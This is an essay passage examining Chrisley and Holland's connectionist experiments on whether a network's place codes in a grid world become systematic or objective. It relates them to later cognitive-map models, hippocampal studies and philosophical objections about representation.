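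Fodor and Pylyshyn use "systematic" to describe how a thinker's possible thoughts are related to each other, while Chrisley and Holland use it to describe how a code is related to a place. Someone who can think both thoughts about the dog and the cat may still fail to recognise the same dog on two occasions. Chrisley and Holland say that theirs is a technical term, and that they suspect it is connected to the older uses but are not clear how.

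The crossing suggests one possible connection. While the network has separate codes for the two visits to the cell, it can reliably predict only the result of moving north on the first visit and east on the second. Once the codes are equivalent, it can combine the cell with either move and predict the result. This is a very limited form of the rearranging that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must be able to do.

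## Did the network's representations of places become more objective?

In his 1994 thesis, Andy Holland confirmed the effect Chrisley had reported. When the agent's route passed through the same cell twice, the network's codes for the two visits reliably became more similar during training. But Holland also found that codes for visits to different cells became more similar if those cells gave the same sensation.

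This is a serious problem for the 1993 claim. A man who greets everyone with red hair as Tom will always greet the red-haired Tom correctly, but he hasn't learned to recognise him. Likewise, if the network merges any two visits that feel the same, we learn nothing about its grasp of a cell when it merges two visits to that cell. Chrisley and Holland conceded in their joint report that at least some of the convergence could be a lucky by-product of this cruder tendency. They responded by changing how they compared codes and looking for conditions under which the network would keep lookalike places apart.

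### Comparing codes by their predictions

A location code is a list of five activity levels, so a theorist can treat it as a point in a five-dimensional space and measure its distance from another code. Chrisley relied too much on such distances in 1993. They don't reliably show how much the network's predictions will differ, since a small change in a code may alter more of them than a larger change would.

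Functional equivalence compares two codes by the predictions the network makes from them, rather than by the distance between them. The theorist gives the network one code with each of the eight moves in turn and records the eight sensations it predicts. She then does the same with the other code and counts the matching predictions.

Chrisley and Holland illustrate the difference with three codes from a trained network, C29, C24 and C33, numbered by the moves that produced them. C29 is closer to C33 (a distance of 0.74) than to C24 (0.87), but it agrees with C33 on only four of the eight neighbouring sensations and with C24 on five. This reverses the order, though by only one prediction.

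They also counted matching bits, because two codes that disagreed only about the first bit of every sensation would share 75% of their bits but no complete sensations. A third measure used the average distance between the predicted sensations, including the one for the current cell. None of these measures tests whether the predictions are correct, since two codes can lead to the same eight wrong predictions.

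### Seven routes through two similar places

The new hypothesis was that the network would represent a place systematically only if the agent's encounters with it, and with places like it, made this useful for prediction. To test this, Chrisley and Holland chose cells (4,3) and (5,5), numbered by column and then row, which both give the sensation 1001. They designed seven routes that visit each of these cells four times, and trained the network on each route until it could predict the sensations along it. A few runs ended with one or two errors, but none at the two cells or next to them.

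On one of the routes, the agent always leaves (4,3) to the east, where it senses 1010, and always leaves (5,5) to the north, where it senses 0100. The network can use a single code for both cells on this route, as long as the code leads to 1010 when combined with a move east and to 0100 when combined with a move north. Confusing the cells never causes an error, so nothing in the network's training leads it to give them different codes.

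If the agent sometimes goes north from both cells, it will sense 1111 after leaving (4,3) and 0100 after leaving (5,5). The network can make only one prediction from a given code and move, so it will be wrong at one of the cells until it uses different codes for them. Training can lead the network to separate them only if the agent explores.

How the agent enters a place also matters, because the network computes each new code from the previous code and the move. If the agent always arrives from the same neighbouring cell, these inputs are much the same each time, and so is the resulting code. If it arrives from four sides, the network has to turn four different inputs into one code. Chrisley and Holland therefore expected the best results when the agent entered each place from one direction and left it in several.

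To score a route, they took the average functional equivalence between codes for the same cell and subtracted the average between codes for different cells. A negative score means that codes for different cells were, on average, more alike than codes for the same cell. (The printed formula seems to divide twelve same-cell comparisons by six, which would double the first average, so the description in words is the safer guide.)

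| Ways into each cell | Ways out of each cell | Predicted rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, different for the two cells | Several | 1 | 2 |
| One, the same for both cells | Several | 2 | 1 |
| Several | Several | 3 | 5 |
| One, different for the two cells | One, different for the two cells | 4 | 4 |
| One, the same for both cells | One, the same for both cells | 5 | 3 |
| Several | One, the same for both cells | 6 | Bottom two, negative |
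| Several | One, different for the two cells | 7 | Bottom two, negative |

The results broadly matched their expectations, but two predictions failed. They had expected that entering the two cells by different moves would help to separate the codes, but entering both by the same move gave better scores. They could not explain this, and suggested re-examining their assumption that similar inputs tend to produce similar codes. They had also expected the route with several ways in and several ways out to come third, but it came fifth, apparently because the score depends more on consistent codes for one cell than on different codes for different cells.

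### The trouble with a single way in

Chrisley and Holland report perfect generalisation on the two best routes. Each of the four visits to (5,5) taught the network what follows one exit: 0100 to the north, 1001 to the south, 1000 to the east and 0010 to the west. Because the network's codes for the four visits were nearly equivalent, it also predicted correctly from each code what follows the other three exits, and it did not confuse (5,5) with (4,3). These results answer Holland's criticism for those two routes.

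Systematic codes were supposed to matter because they would not depend on how the agent had reached a place, but the routes on which the network did best only partly tested this. On those routes, the agent always reached (5,5) by the same last move from the same cell, and only its earlier path varied. The route with several ways in and out tests this independence better, and the network did poorly on it.

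A lookup table, though much simpler than the network, could have matched its success. On one of the two best routes, the agent enters (5,5) only by moving east from a cell that feels like 0010, and that combination never leads it anywhere else. A table with an entry for "just moved east from 0010", listing what followed each exit, would yield all the same predictions. But nothing in the table would represent a place independently of how the agent got there. The network may not have worked like this, especially as it had no direct input from its sensations, but its perfect generalisation doesn't rule it out.

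The evidence is also limited, because Chrisley and Holland tried only one route of each type, with one pair of cells, in one small simulated world. The sensations around a cell affect its codes too, so a different pair of cells might have changed the rankings, including those that went against the predictions. They hoped to use a physical robot later, and they also postponed the harder test of predicting the result of a move the agent had never made.

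One result looked better than they had expected. For one of the best routes, a cluster analysis, which arranges codes in a tree with similar codes on the same branch, suggested to them that codes had become systematic for every cell, not just the two they were studying. They wondered whether learning a few places systematically might help a network learn the rest.

The tree is weak support for this, since it is based on the distances they had just found unreliable. It also doesn't quite fit the claim. Codes for the home cell appear at opposite ends of the tree, with three from visits when the agent arrived moving south or south-east, and four from visits when it was moving west or north.

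Two weeks later, Thornton, a colleague at Sussex, raised a more general doubt about cluster analysis in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (1994). Thornton discussed Jeff Elman's network for predicting the next word in a sentence. The network's internal codes formed clusters that matched grammatical and semantic categories. Finch and Chater had since found similar clusters without a network, by counting which words occur near which others in a large collection of newsgroup messages. Thornton concluded that the clusters are primarily evidence about the statistics of the training material, not about the network.

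Thornton does not discuss Chrisley's network, and functional equivalence avoids part of the criticism because it tests what the network does with a code. The rest of the criticism fits the 1994 results rather well, since the routes differed in the statistics of the agent's experience and the scores differed accordingly. Chrisley and Holland could welcome this, because their hypothesis was about which experiences lead to systematic codes. But we then learn more from the experiment about those experiences than about connectionist networks in particular.

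### What later networks can do

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because later systems have done much better at learning maps from ambiguous sensations. In *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) describe an influential model that has several internal states, or "clones", for each sensation and learns which clones follow which after each move. One clone of 1001 could come to stand for (4,3) and another for (5,5). Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to build a cognitive map* that this is possible because places that look identical usually differ in what comes next. Chrisley and Holland relied on the same fact.

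Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, trained a version of this model by gradient descent, the general method to which backpropagation belongs. Their smallest world has sixteen places that share four handwritten digits, and the agent sees a new image of the digit on each visit. Their largest has 87 places. In all four worlds, the model recovered every connection between neighbouring places, and 95% to 98% of the time the active clone was one that mainly stood for the agent's actual location.

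The agent in these worlds wandered at random for at least 40,000 steps, entering and leaving places in many directions, whereas Chrisley's network had to learn from about thirty moves. Nikzad and colleagues also gave their model clones from the start and set the number by hand. The model therefore had to learn which clone belonged where, but didn't have to learn that one sensation might need several codes.

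A network closer to Chrisley's has passed the test he and Holland postponed. Ventura, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network*, scattered four to six letters on a plane and trained a network to predict which letter it would find after a given jump. Unlike Chrisley's network, it also received the letter at its current position. After training on about eight million scenes, it could learn a new one within about 35 steps without changing its weights. When the researchers withheld certain jumps for the first 100 steps, the network predicted their results correctly 99.2% of the time.

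Chrisley's network had to learn from a single route both how moves combine and what was where. Ventura and colleagues' network had already learned from other scenes how jumps combine, so in a new scene it only had to find out where the letters were. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) distinguish the two problems more explicitly by designing networks that track position separately from what is observed there. They report near-perfect generalisation to conditions unlike those in training.

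There is also evidence that animals go through something like the stage Holland identified. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, recorded thousands of neurons in each of eleven mice as they learned two virtual tracks. Each track had four stretches of identical grey wall. At first, the patterns of activity for these stretches were fairly similar in most mice, but they became distinct over days of training. The patterns for the two tracks also became more distinct, except at the beginning and end, where they stayed similar in most mice. A mouse that has collected its reward cannot yet know which track comes next, so it has nothing to gain by telling the two apart there.

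This is close to what we would expect from Chrisley and Holland's hypothesis. The clone model reproduced both the final patterns and the order in which they separated, while several standard networks did not naturally do so. Holland's finding therefore looks less damaging, because merging lookalike places may be a normal early stage if the creature later learns to separate them.

### Is a stable place code objective?

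Even if a network always used one code for each place, it might not represent the place objectively, or even represent it at all.

Hutto, in *NonConceptual Content and Objectivity* (1998), accepts that pre-objective content exists, and cites Chrisley's example of an infant who can represent her mother behind her and a glass in front of her, but not the glass behind her. But Hutto doubts that a creature could reach objectivity alone. Following Donald Davidson, he holds that it must notice another creature responding to the same thing it is responding to, and so discover that there are other perspectives on the world. William Child had suggested that a solitary creature might instead compare its own responses at different times. Hutto replies that the creature would first have to recognise the thing as the same one, which already presupposes a grasp of objectivity.

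This reply threatens the use of systematic codes as a measure of objectivity. Responding alike on two visits to a cell isn't objectivity, and a network that recognises the cell as the same one must have become objective already. Chrisley and Holland could answer that objectivity comes in degrees, and that recognising a place may require only a little of it. Hutto points out that most three-year-olds have trouble understanding that someone else's belief may differ from their own. But infants can keep track of hidden objects long before that, so his standard seems too strict for the sense of objectivity that Chrisley started from, in which a thing can exist while nobody perceives it.

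Even by that standard, the network does not get far. It can predict what the agent would sense in a cell some moves away, so its codes are not tied to the agent's present surroundings. But this is not the same as representing the cell as being there in the meantime. Each cell in the grid world always produces the same sensation, so the agent never has to distinguish a change in a place from a change in its own position. An agent that left fruit in a cell and expected to find it rotten a week later would be a better candidate for representing places objectively.

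The codes have content only if they can be wrong. Hutto argues that even pre-objective content needs correctness conditions, which biological function can supply. A bee's dance has the function of sending other bees to nectar, so a dance that sends them elsewhere is a mistake. The network's training supplies a similar standard for its predictions, which are wrong when they don't match the remembered sensations. But the training doesn't determine whether a code represents (5,5) in particular. When the network used one code for both cells without making any prediction errors, we could say either that it misrepresented one of them or that it correctly represented "a cell that feels like 1001".

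A related worry is that the map exists only for the scientist who reads it. Guest and Martin, in *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?* (2025), point out that the temperature and dampness of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but we would not normally conclude that the brick represents the weather. They argue that correlations between brain activity and places are no better evidence of a map in the brain. Chrisley and Holland noted that their codes resembled place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that are most active at one location. On Guest and Martin's view, place cells themselves need explaining, so the resemblance would not explain how rats or networks find their way.

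Chrisley's network has an advantage over the brick because it uses its codes to make predictions, and functional equivalence measures that use. We can't assume that much larger networks use their codes in this way. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 networks on records of chess games and decoded the positions of the pieces from their internal activity. In most of the networks, the decoded positions played no causal role in predicting the next move.

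However, Chrisley and Holland sorted the codes by cell themselves before scoring them. The network learned only from predicting sensations. If two cells led to the same sensations after every possible series of moves, a second code would not improve its predictions, whereas a person can understand that two rooms that are exactly alike are still two rooms.
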